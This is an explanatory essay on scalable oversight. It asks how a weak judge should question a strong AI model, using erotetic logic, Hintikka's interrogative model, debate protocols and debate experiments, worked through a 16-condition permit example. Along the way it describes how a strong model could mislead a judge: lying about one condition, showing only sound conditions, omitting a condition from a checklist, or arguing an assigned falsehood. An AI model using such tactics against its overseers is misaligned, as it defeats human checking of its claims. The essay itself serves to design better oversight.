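# Which questions should a weak judge ask a strong AI model? Logics of questioning, complexity theory and debate experiments

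## The problem: a judge who can check only a little

Scalable oversight is the study of how people, or weaker AI models, can supervise AI systems that know more or can do more than they can. In much of this work, a strong model (the more capable system) makes a claim, and a judge, who may be a person or a less capable model, must decide whether the claim is true. The judge cannot work out the answer alone or read everything that might support it, and has no guarantee that the strong model is honest or right. The judge can only ask a few questions and check a few answers, so a great deal depends on which questions are asked and who picks them.

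Logicians have studied questions and answers as formal objects since the 1950s, and complexity theorists have worked out what a weak verifier can learn from powerful, untrusted informants. More recently, researchers have begun to test this setup in experiments with human and model judges.

### Why the judge cannot just read the argument

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge produced the proof with the company's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that no paper in ordinary language came with the proof and that the written version runs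 to 60,000 pages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a 265-page draft guide that a mathematician at Waterloo posted two days after the release. The guide still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

Nobody could have judged the proof by reading it, but the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it as correct within a day, without anyone having to understand why the hypothesis is true. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) is based on four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days before the release, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He asked whether the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not some other, and whether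 independent proof checkers accept the result. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which was part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the library and obtained the same proof file, two separate tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version, and several checkers in different programming languages passed the proof.

In mathematics, a machine can check all 17 million lines and leave people only a few small things to settle, but most claims have no such checker. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts a legal contract. Any passage may matter (misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions), only people can judge what a passage means, and having experts read every contract in full would cost far too much.

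The judge also cannot rely on a general impression of the answer. Developers commonly train models on human ratings of their outputs. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training will teach a model to sound truthful without necessarily being truthful.

### The 16-condition claim

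Suppose, for example, that a rule grants a permit to any application that meets 16 conditions. A strong model has read the application and its several hundred pages of attachments, and claims that the application meets all 16. The judge can check any single condition by finding the right document and comparing it with the rule, but doesn't have time to check them all.

Suppose 15 of the conditions hold and condition 11 fails. That condition requires unbroken insurance for the previous year, but the applicant's first policy ended on 3 March and the next began on 12 March.

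No single check here is hard, but the judge has to know where to look. One failed check is enough to refute the claim, while a passed check still leaves fifteen conditions open. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a closely related case, in which a model says that a conference schedule is free of conflicts. As a precaution, the organiser writes out the full list of requirements before the dialogue begins, so that nothing the model says can change it. If the strong model drew up the list instead, it might leave out one of the 16 conditions.

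### Consultancy and two kinds of debate

Researchers have tried several protocols, or fixed rules of exchange, for putting such a claim before a judge.

In *consultancy*, one strong model argues for an assigned answer and the judge may question it. Suppose the consultant is assigned to argue that all 16 conditions hold. It opens with a confident summary and a quotation from the site plan. The judge asks about condition 4 because fire safety seems the most serious matter. The consultant cites the fire certificate, which the judge looks up and finds in order. The judge then asks whether any condition was a close call. The consultant replies that condition 9 took some care but the documents settle it. The judge runs out of time and wrongly accepts the claim, although the consultant answered both questions accurately.

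Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time, without telling the judge when, to imitate the worst that training on human ratings might produce. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested an "open" consultancy, in which the model picks its own side. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), consultancy means only that there is no critic, and nobody forces the model to defend a falsehood. Accuracy figures for "consultancy" from different studies may therefore describe different tasks.

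*Debate* adds a second strong model, which argues for the opposite answer. In *static debate* the judge reads the debate but asks no questions. Debater A states that the application meets all 16 conditions. Debater B answers that it fails condition 11 and quotes the dates of the two policies. A replies that a letter from the insurer extended the first policy. B quotes the letter, which extends the cover of a different building. The judge now only has to decide whether the letter extended the first policy, and can do so from the quoted text.

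*Interactive debate* lets the judge question the debaters as well. Suppose B argues badly, complaining only that the insurance papers look irregular, while A insists they are in order. A judge who could only read might well side with A. This judge asks B to name the condition and the page, and B cites condition 11 and the two dates. The judge then asks A which document covers 10 March, and A can't produce one.

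The experiments implement this outline differently. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran three rounds in which the debaters wrote simultaneously, and in the interactive version everyone could see the judge's remarks. Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop and deducted a little from the judge's score for each extra round. In both studies the debaters had read a story that the judge had not, and the judge could be sure only of the quotations that a tool marked as verbatim. Kenton and colleagues added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where the judge and debaters see the same material but the judge is a weaker model. The 16-condition claim is more like the hidden story than the hard mathematics problem, because the judge can understand condition 11 once it comes up. Judges in all three studies were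 more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to argue an assigned side, except in one comparison with GPT-4 as the debater.

### Who chooses what to check

The judge who accepted the faulty application had checked condition 4, while the judges who rejected it had checked condition 11. Three parties could choose which condition a judge checks.

The judge knows the least of anyone involved, though it is the obvious candidate to choose the questions because it has to be satisfied. A judge who doesn't know where the fault lies has one chance in 16 of picking it, and a judge with a wrong idea of where faults usually lie does worse. The strong model's answers can also influence what the judge asks next. In the consultancy above, the remark about condition 9 gave the judge a reason to spend the last few minutes there.

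An opposing debater has the same knowledge as the model it opposes and an incentive to find the weak point. Complexity theorists have built protocols in which such an opponent finds the flaw and the judge checks it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which one debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a single step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In theory, this *single-step challenge* lets a judge with little time decide very hard problems. But it requires an opponent that can find the flaw and has an incentive to expose it. If both debaters are copies of one model, they might both misread the insurer's letter, and the error would go unchallenged.

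The judge can draw a number from 1 to 16 at random and check that condition, which requires neither insight nor an opponent. If the claim is false, the check exposes it with probability at least 1/16, whatever the strong model says, because the model cannot influence the draw. Zhang and colleagues obtain the corresponding bound, 1/J, for a schedule with J requirements. The guarantee is weak, but it holds against a model of any ability.

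The strong model is a poor fourth candidate for choosing what to check, because it could show the judge fifteen sound conditions and stop there. A judge who follows the model's presentation of the evidence has unknowingly let the model choose.

Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes an early demonstration that gives some idea of how much the choice of evidence can matter. Two models argued over whether an image showed a 5 or a 6, and took turns revealing single pixels to a weaker judge. After six rounds, the judge named the digit correctly 89% of the time, against 59% with the same number of randomly chosen pixels. Recognizing a digit is very different from assessing a permit application, and the comparison did not include a judge who chose the pixels.

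### What a theory of questioning must handle

To guide any of these choosers, a theory has to address whether a question bears on the claim, whether the judge can believe the answer, and whether the judge can check it. A question can do well on one of these and fail on another.

Even experts can easily misjudge whether a question bears on the claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models, many of them with Lean code attached. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, Buzzard counted about 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the conjecture. But a reader who asked only whether Lean had accepted the code would have received a true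 answer that did not settle whether the conjecture had been proved. Asking whether the applicant's insurance policies are genuine is the same kind of mistake.

The judge can't simply believe the strong model, which may be deceptive or wrong. OpenAI has retracted three of the 722 papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. If the strong model says that the applicant's cover was continuous, the judge needs a reason to believe it besides the model's fluency. A verified quotation provides one, but only for the words quoted. A consultant can quote the second policy accurately and omit its start date.

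A judge may be unable to check an answer even when it is true and relevant. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, which took a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For most claims, most judges cannot borrow the resources they would need to check them.

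Zhang and colleagues come close to defining an adequate response by these demands. The response must be admissible under the rules, truthful, checkable, and sufficient to pass the check when the judge carries it out correctly. They also do not count answers to clarifying questions as evidence. Asking the model to explain an entry may show the judge where to look next, but a good explanation does not make the claim any more acceptable.

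The demands also conflict. "Does the application meet all 16 conditions?" addresses the claim exactly, but the judge cannot check the answer. The judge can check "Is page 3 signed?" in a second, but the answer may not help decide the claim. The useful questions lie somewhere in between, and one would hope that logic could help find them.

### Logics made for inquiry

Erotetic logic studies questions, their answers and the inferences that lead from one question to another. One of its best-known relatives is the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's interrogative model, which *Using interrogative logic to teach classical logic* (2015) describes as a two-person game between an inquirer and a source of information. The inquirer tries to settle one big question by asking smaller ones and drawing deductions from the answers.

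This model of inquiry closely resembles a judge with 16 conditions and a strong AI model to question, but it was meant to describe scientific research and learning, and in its basic form the inquirer can take the source's answers as true. Logics of questions mostly deal with whether a question bears on the claim, and much less with belief or the effort of checking. They are rarely applied to AI, and those applications tend to be about AI questioning people rather than people overseeing AI. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), for example, uses a theory of questions to explore how an AI system might ask people questions that improve their judgement by their own standards. No established school joins the logic of questions to the oversight of strong models, so most of the links between them in the following sections are proposals, not the settled view of either field.

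### Three words with more than one meaning

The two literatures also share some vocabulary without sharing the meanings.

Hintikka calls the party that answers the inquirer Nature or the *Oracle*. "Answer source" is a safer name, because papers on debate use "oracle" for nearly the opposite role. In complexity theory, an oracle is a device that answers any small question in a single step. Papers on debate, including the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), use an oracle to represent the human's own verdicts rather than the party being questioned, and the proofs usually assume that these verdicts are correct.

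*Soundness* means different things for questions and protocols. A question is sound if at least one of its direct answers is true, where a direct answer says just enough to settle the question. "In which month did the insurance lapse?" is sound only if the insurance did lapse. A protocol's soundness limits how often it accepts a false claim, while its completeness guarantees how often it accepts a true one. Under the 2023 definition, whatever the dishonest debater does, a debate must accept true claims with probability at least *c* and false ones with probability at most *s*, where *c* is above one half and *s* is below it. Programmers also speak of a "soundness bug" in Lean, meaning a flaw that could let it accept an invalid proof. Lean has had one, according to the post on Xena.

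In the 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, *cross-examination* means that the opposing debater points at one step, and nobody has to ask a question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) similarly calls the debater who argues against the claim the "cross-examiner". If we call the procedure a "single-step challenge" instead, "cross-examination" can keep its courtroom sense of questioning meant to expose an error or inconsistency in what someone has already said. We still have to specify who is asking, because a judge has to find the weak point unaided, while an opposing debater may already know where it is.

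## Erotetic logic: which questions follow from which

The philosopher Charles Hamblin held that knowing a question means knowing what counts as an answer to it. The logician Andrzej Wiśniewski makes this a working assumption in *Erotetic Search Scenarios, Problem-Solving, and Deduction* (2004): for any question Q, one can specify the set of its direct answers, dQ. "Does the application meet condition 11?" has two direct answers, yes and no. "Which of the 16 conditions does it meet?" has 65,536, one for every combination of passes and failures. A direct answer may be false, because it only has to be one of the possibilities the question leaves open.

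Some ordinary questions have no such set of answers. *Questions and Inferences* (Wiśniewski, 2001) mentions why-questions and how-questions as the usual examples. A judge might want to ask the strong model why it is so sure about the insurance, but the logic is less useful for such questions.

Wiśniewski has developed *inferential erotetic logic* since the late 1980s. Like ordinary logic, it specifies which statements follow from which, but it also specifies which questions follow from statements and from other questions. This is useful to a judge who cannot answer the big question directly and has to replace it with smaller ones. In Hintikka's interrogative model, by contrast, questions bring in new information but never serve as premises or conclusions.

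### How statements raise a question

In his survey of the field, a chapter in Cordes's collection *Asking and Answering* (2021), Wiśniewski rejects the inference "Andrew is rich. Andrew is happy. So, is Andrew happy?" because the premises already contain the answer. He gives a better example in which the premises are that there is a cat in this room and that someone let it in, and the question is who let it in. These premises guarantee that the question has an answer but don't supply it.

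Wiśniewski calls this relation *evocation*. To define it he uses a kind of entailment between sets of statements. X ⊫ Y means that whenever every statement in X is true, at least one statement in Y is true, though not necessarily the same one each time. A set of statements X evokes a question Q if

1. X ⊫ dQ, and
2. for each A in dQ, X ⊯ {A}.

In words, if the statements in X are all true, then Q is a sound question, meaning it has a true direct answer. But X does not entail any particular direct answer.

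Suppose the judge learns from an official who has seen the file that the application fails at least one condition. This evokes the question "Which condition does it fail?", which has 16 direct answers. Before the official spoke, the judge had no guarantee that any of the 16 was true.

Evocation also gives a test for loaded questions. Every direct answer to "Which document extended the first policy?" entails that some document extended it. This is a *presupposition* of the question, and if it is false, no direct answer is true. A judge who picks up debater A's wording and asks this question has already conceded the point in dispute. The statements the judge has established do not evoke the question.

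Under this definition, however, contradictory premises evoke no question, because in classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, including every answer to every question. Yet if debater A says that the cover was continuous and debater B says that it was not, the judge has good reason to ask which of them is right. Wiśniewski acknowledges that questions often arise from inconsistencies, and points to modified logics that can deal with them. The judge can also avoid the problem by accepting as premises only that A and B made these statements, not that either statement is true.

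### How one question leads to another

The chapter in Cordes's collection gives an example of an inference that starts from one question and ends in another. The first question is whether Andrew went to London, Paris or Moscow. We know that he went to London if he took his umbrella, and to Paris or Moscow if he did not. This leads to the second question, whether he took his umbrella. The inference is good because either answer would rule out at least one city.

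Wiśniewski holds that "Is Andrew a logician?" does not lead to "Is Andrew married?", because the questions are unrelated. He also rejects the inference from "Did Andrew leave for Chicago or New York?" to "Did Andrew leave for the US?" These questions seem related, but answering "yes" to the second would not rule out either city.

The relation that holds in the umbrella case is *erotetic implication*. A question Q implies a question Q₁ on the basis of a set of statements X, in symbols Im(Q, X, Q₁), if

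1. for each A in dQ, X ∪ {A} ⊫ dQ₁, and
2. for each B in dQ₁, there is a non-empty proper subset Y of dQ such that X ∪ {B} ⊫ Y.

Clause 1 requires Q₁ to be sound, meaning that it has a true answer, whenever Q is sound and the statements in X are true. Clause 2 requires every direct answer to Q₁ to narrow down the answers to Q. Wiśniewski calls this "open-minded cognitive usefulness", because Q₁ has to be worth asking whatever its answer turns out to be.

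This rules out the question from section 1 about whether the applicant's insurance policies are genuine. More surprisingly, it rules out going straight from "Does the application meet all 16 conditions?" to "Does it meet condition 11?", because a "yes" would leave both verdicts possible, even though a "no" would refute the claim. The main question therefore doesn't imply the question about condition 11, which is the most useful check in the case.

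Wiśniewski acknowledges that this requirement may well seem too strict, but replies that in experiments and collections of real dialogues, people quite often moved to questions that meet it. David Hitchcock's pilot study, in another chapter of the same book, gives less support. It found that speakers' arguments for questions do not always follow evocation or erotetic implication. In *Managing Multiple Information Sources for a Questioning Agenda*, Łupkowski and Urbański (2024) mention weak and "falsificationist" versions of the relation that could replace the strict one. A falsificationist version sounds closer to what a judge needs, since one failed condition is enough to refute the claim. The standard theory keeps the strict version and reaches condition 11 indirectly.

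### A search scenario for two conditions

Suppose that p is true if and only if q and r are both true. The judge wants to know whether p is true, and can look up q and r separately. Common sense suggests looking up q, and then r if q turns out to be true. Wiśniewski's *search scenario* arrives at the same plan, but each question in it has to follow from an earlier one by erotetic implication:

1. Main question: is p true?
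2. Premise: p ≡ q ∧ r (p if and only if q and r).
3. Is q ∧ r true?
4. Is q true, and is r true?
5. *Ask:* is q true?
   - If q is false, p is false.
   - If q is true, *ask:* is r true? If r is true, p is true. If r is false, p is false.

The judge asks only about q and r. Line 4 is a different question from line 3, although the two look alike, because line 4 has four direct answers: q ∧ r, q ∧ ¬r, ¬q ∧ r and ¬q ∧ ¬r. Without line 4, the plan would go directly from "Is q ∧ r true?" to "Is q true?". That step is invalid because q ∧ r may be either true or false if q is true.

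With the four-way question in between, both steps are valid. Each of its four answers settles whether q ∧ r is true, so line 3 implies line 4. Learning that q is true removes the two answers that contain ¬q, and learning that q is false removes the other two, so line 4 implies the question about q. A chain of valid steps can therefore lead to a question that the main question does not imply directly, which means that erotetic implication is not transitive. This is why scenarios contain questions that serve only as intermediate steps and are never asked.

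A search scenario for a question Q is a finite tree with Q at its root and a direct answer to Q at the end of every branch. No premise may be a direct answer to Q. Every other question on a branch must follow by erotetic implication from an earlier question, alone or together with earlier statements. Every statement must be a premise, an answer to the question just before it, or a consequence of earlier statements. The tree forks only where the inquirer asks something, and there it must have a branch for each direct answer.

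### From two conditions to sixteen

*A Formal Approach to Exploring the Interrogator's Perspective in the Turing Test* (Łupkowski, 2011) gives a scenario for any number of conditions. In the Turing test, an interrogator questions an unseen player to decide whether it is a person or a machine. In Łupkowski's model, the player first claims to be human, and the interrogator then asks questions and gives a verdict, so the game has much the same form as consultancy. The interrogator lists conditions that every human meets and that only a human meets in full, and checks them one by one. If the player fails any of them, the verdict is "machine".

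In the permit example, p is the claim, C₁ to C₁₆ are the conditions, and the premise is p ≡ C₁ ∧ … ∧ C₁₆. The four-way question becomes a 65,536-way question about all the conditions together. It implies each of the questions from "Is C₁ true?" to "Is C₁₆ true?", because either answer removes half of the combinations. The scenario has 17 branches, of which 16 end in rejection, one for each condition that might be the first to fail, and one ends in acceptance after all 16 conditions pass. A judge who checks the conditions in numerical order finds the gap in the insurance at the eleventh check.

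Each pass halves the number of combinations, but the number remaining is a poor guide to whether the claim is true. After ten passes, 64 of the 65,536 combinations remain, and the claim is false in 63 of them. After 15 passes, two remain, and the claim is false in one. These counts of possibilities are not probabilities. A judge who stops early has narrowed down the joint question without answering the main one.

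Condition 11, that the cover was unbroken, holds if the second policy began as soon as the first ended, or if the insurer's letter extended a policy across the gap and concerned the right building. A judge can write a separate scenario for this condition and insert it where the main scenario has the question "Is C₁₁ true?" Wiśniewski calls this *embedding*. The judge first asks whether the two policies meet, and they do not. The judge then asks whether the letter extends a policy across the gap, and it does. Finally, the judge asks whether the letter concerns the applicant's building. It does not, so condition 11 fails and the main scenario ends in rejection. The two debaters in section 1 took the judge through almost the same steps.

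Embedding works for any compound question. Wiśniewski gives a standard scenario for each of the usual connectives ("not", "and", "or", "if … then", "if and only if"). Where a scenario asks about a compound statement, one inserts the standard scenario for its main connective, and repeats this until only simple statements remain. Every statement is finite, so the process stops. It follows that for every compound yes-no question there is a complete scenario that asks only atomic yes-no questions, that is, questions about the simplest statements from which the compound one is built. ("Complete" means that every direct answer to the main question stands at the end of some branch.)

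This result sounds the most promising for oversight because it splits a claim too big to check into pieces that may be small enough. But "atomic" only means that the formal language does not divide the statement further. "The letter concerns the applicant's building" could be atomic and still take a lawyer a week to check. Wiśniewski recommends designing scenarios whose questions the inquirer has the means to answer, and says a scenario for a particular field will probably need an expert as well as a logician.

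### The Golden Path Theorem

The main guarantee for search scenarios is the Golden Path Theorem. If a scenario has a sound main question and only true premises, then at least one of its paths contains only true statements and sound questions and ends in a true direct answer to the main question.

This holds because the path begins with a sound question and true premises, from which erotetic implication leads only to sound questions and entailment leads only to true statements. Each question on the path is therefore sound, so one of its direct answers is true, and the scenario has a branch for that answer. One can therefore follow the true answers to the end of the scenario.

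For the faulty application, the golden path consists of ten passes, a failure at condition 11 and the correct verdict that the claim is false. But the theorem only guarantees that this path exists. Whether the judge stays on it depends on the answer the judge accepts at each fork. Suppose the judge trusts the strong model, and the model falsely answers "yes" at condition 11. The judge then moves to the branch where C₁₁ is true, continues through conditions 12 to 16 and accepts the false claim, even though every question was relevant and sound and every inference was valid.

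Wiśniewski distinguishes *hypothetical moves*, in which the inquirer adds an answer only to see what would follow from it, from *information-gaining moves*, in which the inquirer has a reason to rely on the answer. One acceptable reason is that the answer comes from an external source the inquirer considers reliable. The logic assumes that this trust is justified and includes no test of it.

The distinction could still be useful in oversight. A judge could record everything the strong model says as hypothetical and upgrade an answer only after looking it up. The judge would then know exactly which unchecked answers the verdict depends on. If the model has answered "yes" 16 times and the judge has looked up three of those answers, the verdict still depends on 13 unchecked answers.

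For one class of questions, a strong model cannot reach the wrong answer without contradicting itself. An example is "If p implies q, and p is true, is q true?" Wiśniewski shows that one can build a scenario for this question in which every path to "no" contains two answers that contradict each other, so the judge can conclude "yes" without asking anyone anything. Wiśniewski also proves that a statement has a scenario of this kind if and only if it is a truth of propositional logic. The claim about the permit is not such a truth. All 65,536 combinations of passes and failures are consistent, so a strong model can lie about condition 11 without contradicting anything else it has said, and the judge has to look at the policies.

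The premises can be false as well. Łupkowski calls it "a very strong assumption" that they are all true, because there is no agreed list of what makes a player human. The rule for the permit is much clearer, but 15 honest answers still lead to the wrong verdict if the strong model draws up the list and leaves out condition 11.

### Tasks instead of declarations

Łupkowski advises an interrogator who cannot trust the player to set a chess problem instead of asking "Can you play chess?", which only produces a declaration. He builds this into the scenario by separating the questions interrogators ask themselves from the questions they put to the player. The interrogator decides in advance which answer to a given problem would count in the player's favour. The scenario then includes the question "Did the player give that answer?", which the interrogator can settle by observation.

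In the permit example, "Is condition 11 met?" is a question for the judge to keep in mind. The question to put to the strong model is "Which document covers 10 March?", which the judge in section 1 asked debater A. The model can easily answer "yes" falsely to the first question, but supplying a document when none exists is harder, provided that the judge can check that the document is genuine and reads it properly.

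Łupkowski and Wiśniewski returned to the Turing test in *Turing Interrogative Games* (2011), which draws on recursion theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. They prove that if certain conditions hold, every machine, even one that thinks, loses some interrogative game and so fails an instance of the Turing test. If the conditions do not hold, a machine's success need not be a convincing argument that it thinks.

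This result limits what questioning can show about whether a machine thinks. Failure does not show that the machine cannot think when the conditions hold, and success may not show that it can when they do not. The judge in an oversight protocol has an easier task, because the verdict concerns a claim about an application, not whether the answerer can think. That judge can also open the file, whereas the interrogator in the Turing test has only the answers.

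### Sources that do not know

In the basic theory, the source answers every yes-no question with "yes" or "no". Łupkowski and Urbański add "I don't know" as a third direct answer. They use the mathematician Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, in which a statement can be true, false or undecided. An "and" statement with one undecided part is false if the other part is false, and undecided if the other part is true.

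A scenario for "Are p and q both true?" then has seven paths. Four end in a definite answer, including one that begins with "I don't know" about p, because a "no" about q settles the question. Similarly, in the permit example, if the strong model does not know whether condition 9 is met, the judge can still reject the claim by finding that condition 11 fails, but cannot accept it until somebody settles condition 9. Missing information therefore hinders a judge who is looking for a fault much less than one who is trying to confirm that there is none.

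Łupkowski and Urbański mainly study a questioner, Bob, who has a scenario and several sources to consult. Bob speaks to each source privately, and the sources do not communicate with one another. A source may answer a question, refuse to answer it, or challenge it by asking why Bob wants to know. If challenged, Bob must show that the question follows by erotetic implication from an earlier one. Bob turns to the next source if the current one refuses to answer, or if it does not know and no remaining path leads to a definite answer.

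In their example, Bob wants to know whether p and q are both true. The first source refuses to answer. The second says that p is true but does not know whether q is. The third says that q is true, so Bob concludes that both are true. His record shows that this conclusion depends on the second and third sources, which is useful if one of them later turns out to be unreliable.

They propose two measures for deciding whom to ask. For *cooperativeness*, a source earns one point for each definite answer, half a point for each "I don't know" and nothing for a refusal. In the example, the first source scores 0, the second 1.5 and the third 1. *Success* is the share of paths that end in a definite result, within the scenario that a source would use to work out its own answer. In another example, the three sources have four successful paths out of seven, two out of three, and none out of one. A questioner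 can plot both measures and choose a source that does well enough on each.

All of this explicitly assumes that everyone in the game is honest. Without that assumption, the cooperativeness score would reward lying over admitting ignorance. A strong model that confidently lies about all 16 conditions would earn 16 points, while one that answers 14 truthfully and admits to not knowing about the other two would earn 15. The success ratio does not measure honesty either, and it measures the probability of getting an answer only if the paths are about equally likely.

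The rules for changing sources have a similar weakness. Bob turns to another source when one refuses to answer or does not know, but never to check a definite answer. He would record a false "yes" about condition 11 unchecked, even if the next source had both policies in hand. Łupkowski and Urbański leave inconsistent answers to future work, but the judge in a debate has to deal with them from the beginning.

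### Many valid scenarios

Even with perfectly honest sources, a judge who is short of time has to choose among the questions. A question either follows from another or it does not, so erotetic implication excludes irrelevant questions but does not rank the relevant ones. The judge could check the 16 conditions in about 21 trillion different orders, and every one of them gives a valid scenario with a golden path. A judge who starts with the insurance finds the false claim at the first check, while one who leaves the insurance until last finds it only at the sixteenth.

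Erotetic implication also does not account for the time and effort needed to check an answer. If condition 4 takes two minutes to check and condition 12 takes two days, a scenario that begins with condition 12 is just as valid as one that begins with condition 4. Wiśniewski's chapter in Cordes's collection does mention operations for optimising scenarios and generating them automatically. But a shorter tree is better for the judge only if its questions are also practical to check and likely to expose a fault. Estimating that requires probabilities, which the definition of erotetic implication does not supply. Łupkowski reaches much the same conclusion about the Turing test, where an interrogator would need at least some reasoning with probabilities to use his scenarios in practice.

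A judge with time for three checks can choose them in 560 ways, all equally good by the standard of erotetic implication.

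## Hintikka's interrogative model: questioning as a game of strategy

A judge with 560 equally valid ways to use three checks needs some idea of which questions are better than others. Hintikka developed the interrogative model of inquiry from the 1980s onwards, and expected it to be most useful for studying strategy, that is, how to choose good questions.

In the game, an inquirer starts from premises T and tries to establish a conclusion C with the help of an answer source. In Hintikka's description, quoted in Hamami's *The Interrogative Model of Inquiry meets Dynamic Epistemic Logics* (2010), the inquirer chooses between two moves at each stage. A *deductive move* draws a logical conclusion from what the inquirer has so far. An *interrogative move* asks the answer source a question and adds any answer to the premises. In the basic game, all answers are true.

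The answer source can be almost anything. Hintikka (1987), in *The Fallacy of Fallacies*, mentions experiments, databases, clinical handbooks, patients and witnesses in court. A judge assessing the permit application has at least two sources, the file and the strong model. Answers from the file take time to find, but they are true if the documents are genuine and the judge reads them properly. The strong model answers at once, but its answers may be false. The basic game therefore suits the file much better than it suits the model.

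In *The Interrogative Model of Inquiry as a Logic of Scientific Reasoning*, Mutanen writes A : T ⊢ C when an inquirer can derive C from T with the help of a source's answers about A, the part of the world under investigation. If the inquirer asks nothing, this is ordinary deduction from T. If the source will answer any question, the inquirer can ask whether C is true and doesn't need T. The interesting cases are those where only some answers are available.

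Hintikka therefore does not let the inquirer ask the source the big question directly. He argues that "begging the question" originally meant asking it directly, which broke the rules of the debating games in Plato's Academy. The rule keeps the game from ending in one move. A judge has a more practical reason to follow it, since the answer to the big question would be too big to check.

### Which questions the rules allow

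Before asking a question, the inquirer must establish its presupposition, so a loaded question is an illegal move. In *An Inquisitive Formalization of Interrogative Inquiry*, Hamami writes the presupposition of a question with alternatives γ₁ to γₖ as K(γ₁ ∨ … ∨ γₖ), meaning that the questioner knows (K) that at least one of the alternatives is true. Hintikka also considers less strict versions of the game, in which the answerer may reject the presupposition or the inquirer may assume it without establishing it, at a heavy penalty.

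A yes-no question presupposes only that the answer is yes or no, so the inquirer may ask one at any time.

Suppose the inquirer wants to establish that the claim about the permit is false, using the file as the answer source. The premises are that the claim is true only if condition 11 holds, and that condition 11 holds only if there was no gap between the two policies or some document in the file extended the cover of the applicant's building across the gap. The game might go like this:

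| Move | What the inquirer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks whether there was a gap between the policies | Yes, from 3 to 12 March |
| 2 | Deduces | Condition 11 holds only if a document extended the cover of the applicant's building across the gap |
| 3 | Asks whether exactly one document extends any policy across the gap | Yes |
| 4 | Asks which document it is | The insurer's letter |
| 5 | Asks whether the letter concerns the applicant's building | No |
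| 6 | Deduces | Condition 11 fails, so the claim is false |

The inquirer could not have opened with move 4, because only move 3 establishes that such a document exists. These moves record a single play, whereas a search scenario would have covered every possible answer in advance.

Hintikka also sets a condition on answers, counting one as conclusive only if the questioner knows, or comes to know, what it refers to. If someone asks who robbed the bank, "the richest man in town" may be true, but it is not conclusive for a questioner who doesn't know who that is. A strong model could reply to move 4 with the name of an obscure endorsement, and a judge who could not identify the document would not have a conclusive answer.

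### Permitted moves and good moves

Hintikka compares inquiry to chess, where somebody who knows only how the pieces move can avoid illegal moves but cannot really play. He calls rules about which moves are allowed *definitory* and rules about which moves are good *strategic*. In *Socratic Epistemology*, he complains that the "rules of inference" in logic textbooks are all definitory. A student given 21 premises can use these rules to avoid mistakes, but not to decide which conclusions are worth drawing. Erotetic implication has the same limitation.

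Hintikka adds, following game theory, that we can evaluate a single move only as part of a whole strategy. For example, how good move 1 is in the game above depends on what the judge would do next. A judge who always rejected the application on finding a gap would also reject applicants whose insurer had properly extended their cover.

### The yes-no theorem

Hintikka and his colleagues proved that if an inquirer can establish C by asking questions of any kind, they can also establish it with only yes-no questions. The proof replaces each question with a yes-no question about the answer it received. Move 4, for instance, becomes "Is it the insurer's letter?"

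The theorem seems useful to a judge who can only make simple checks, but it requires that the source will answer the yes-no versions and that the inquirer can think of them. A judge who has never heard of the insurer's letter can ask which document extended the policy, but can hardly ask whether it was the letter. Genot and Gulz (2014), in *Madness in the Method*, read the theorem as a result about reconstructing an argument afterwards.

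Yes-no questions may also take more work. If exactly one of the 16 conditions fails, a single "which" question to a truthful source identifies it. Finding it with yes-no questions takes four, each halving the list, starting with "Is it among the first eight?" But a judge who has to check the answers against the file gains nothing from halving, because confirming that the first eight conditions all hold takes eight checks.

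Hintikka uses the term *range of attention* for the yes-no questions that an inquirer considers possible. Genot and Gulz show why it matters with one of Hintikka's favourite examples, the Sherlock Holmes story about the stolen racehorse Silver Blaze. Inspector Gregory asks whether the suspect, Fitzroy Simpson, had a motive, an opportunity and a weapon, and whether anything places him at the scene. The answers all count against Simpson. Holmes considers whether the watchdog barked at the thief. The dog did not bark, so the thief was someone it knew well, which rules Simpson out. Gregory could have asked about the dog and already knew the answer, but he did not see that it mattered.

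Genot and Gulz argue that Hintikka's model can explain why this question was a good one but not how Holmes came to think of it, since nothing in the premises leads to it. They also point out that when someone asks a question publicly, it enters the range of attention of everyone in the group. This is a good argument for having a second debater. Once debater B has asked which building the letter concerns, the judge can pursue that question without having thought of it.

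### The best question and the best deduction

The central result about strategy applies to what Hintikka calls *pure discovery*, in which all answers are known to be true. He says that choosing the best question is then essentially the same problem as choosing the best premise for the next inference in a purely deductive argument.

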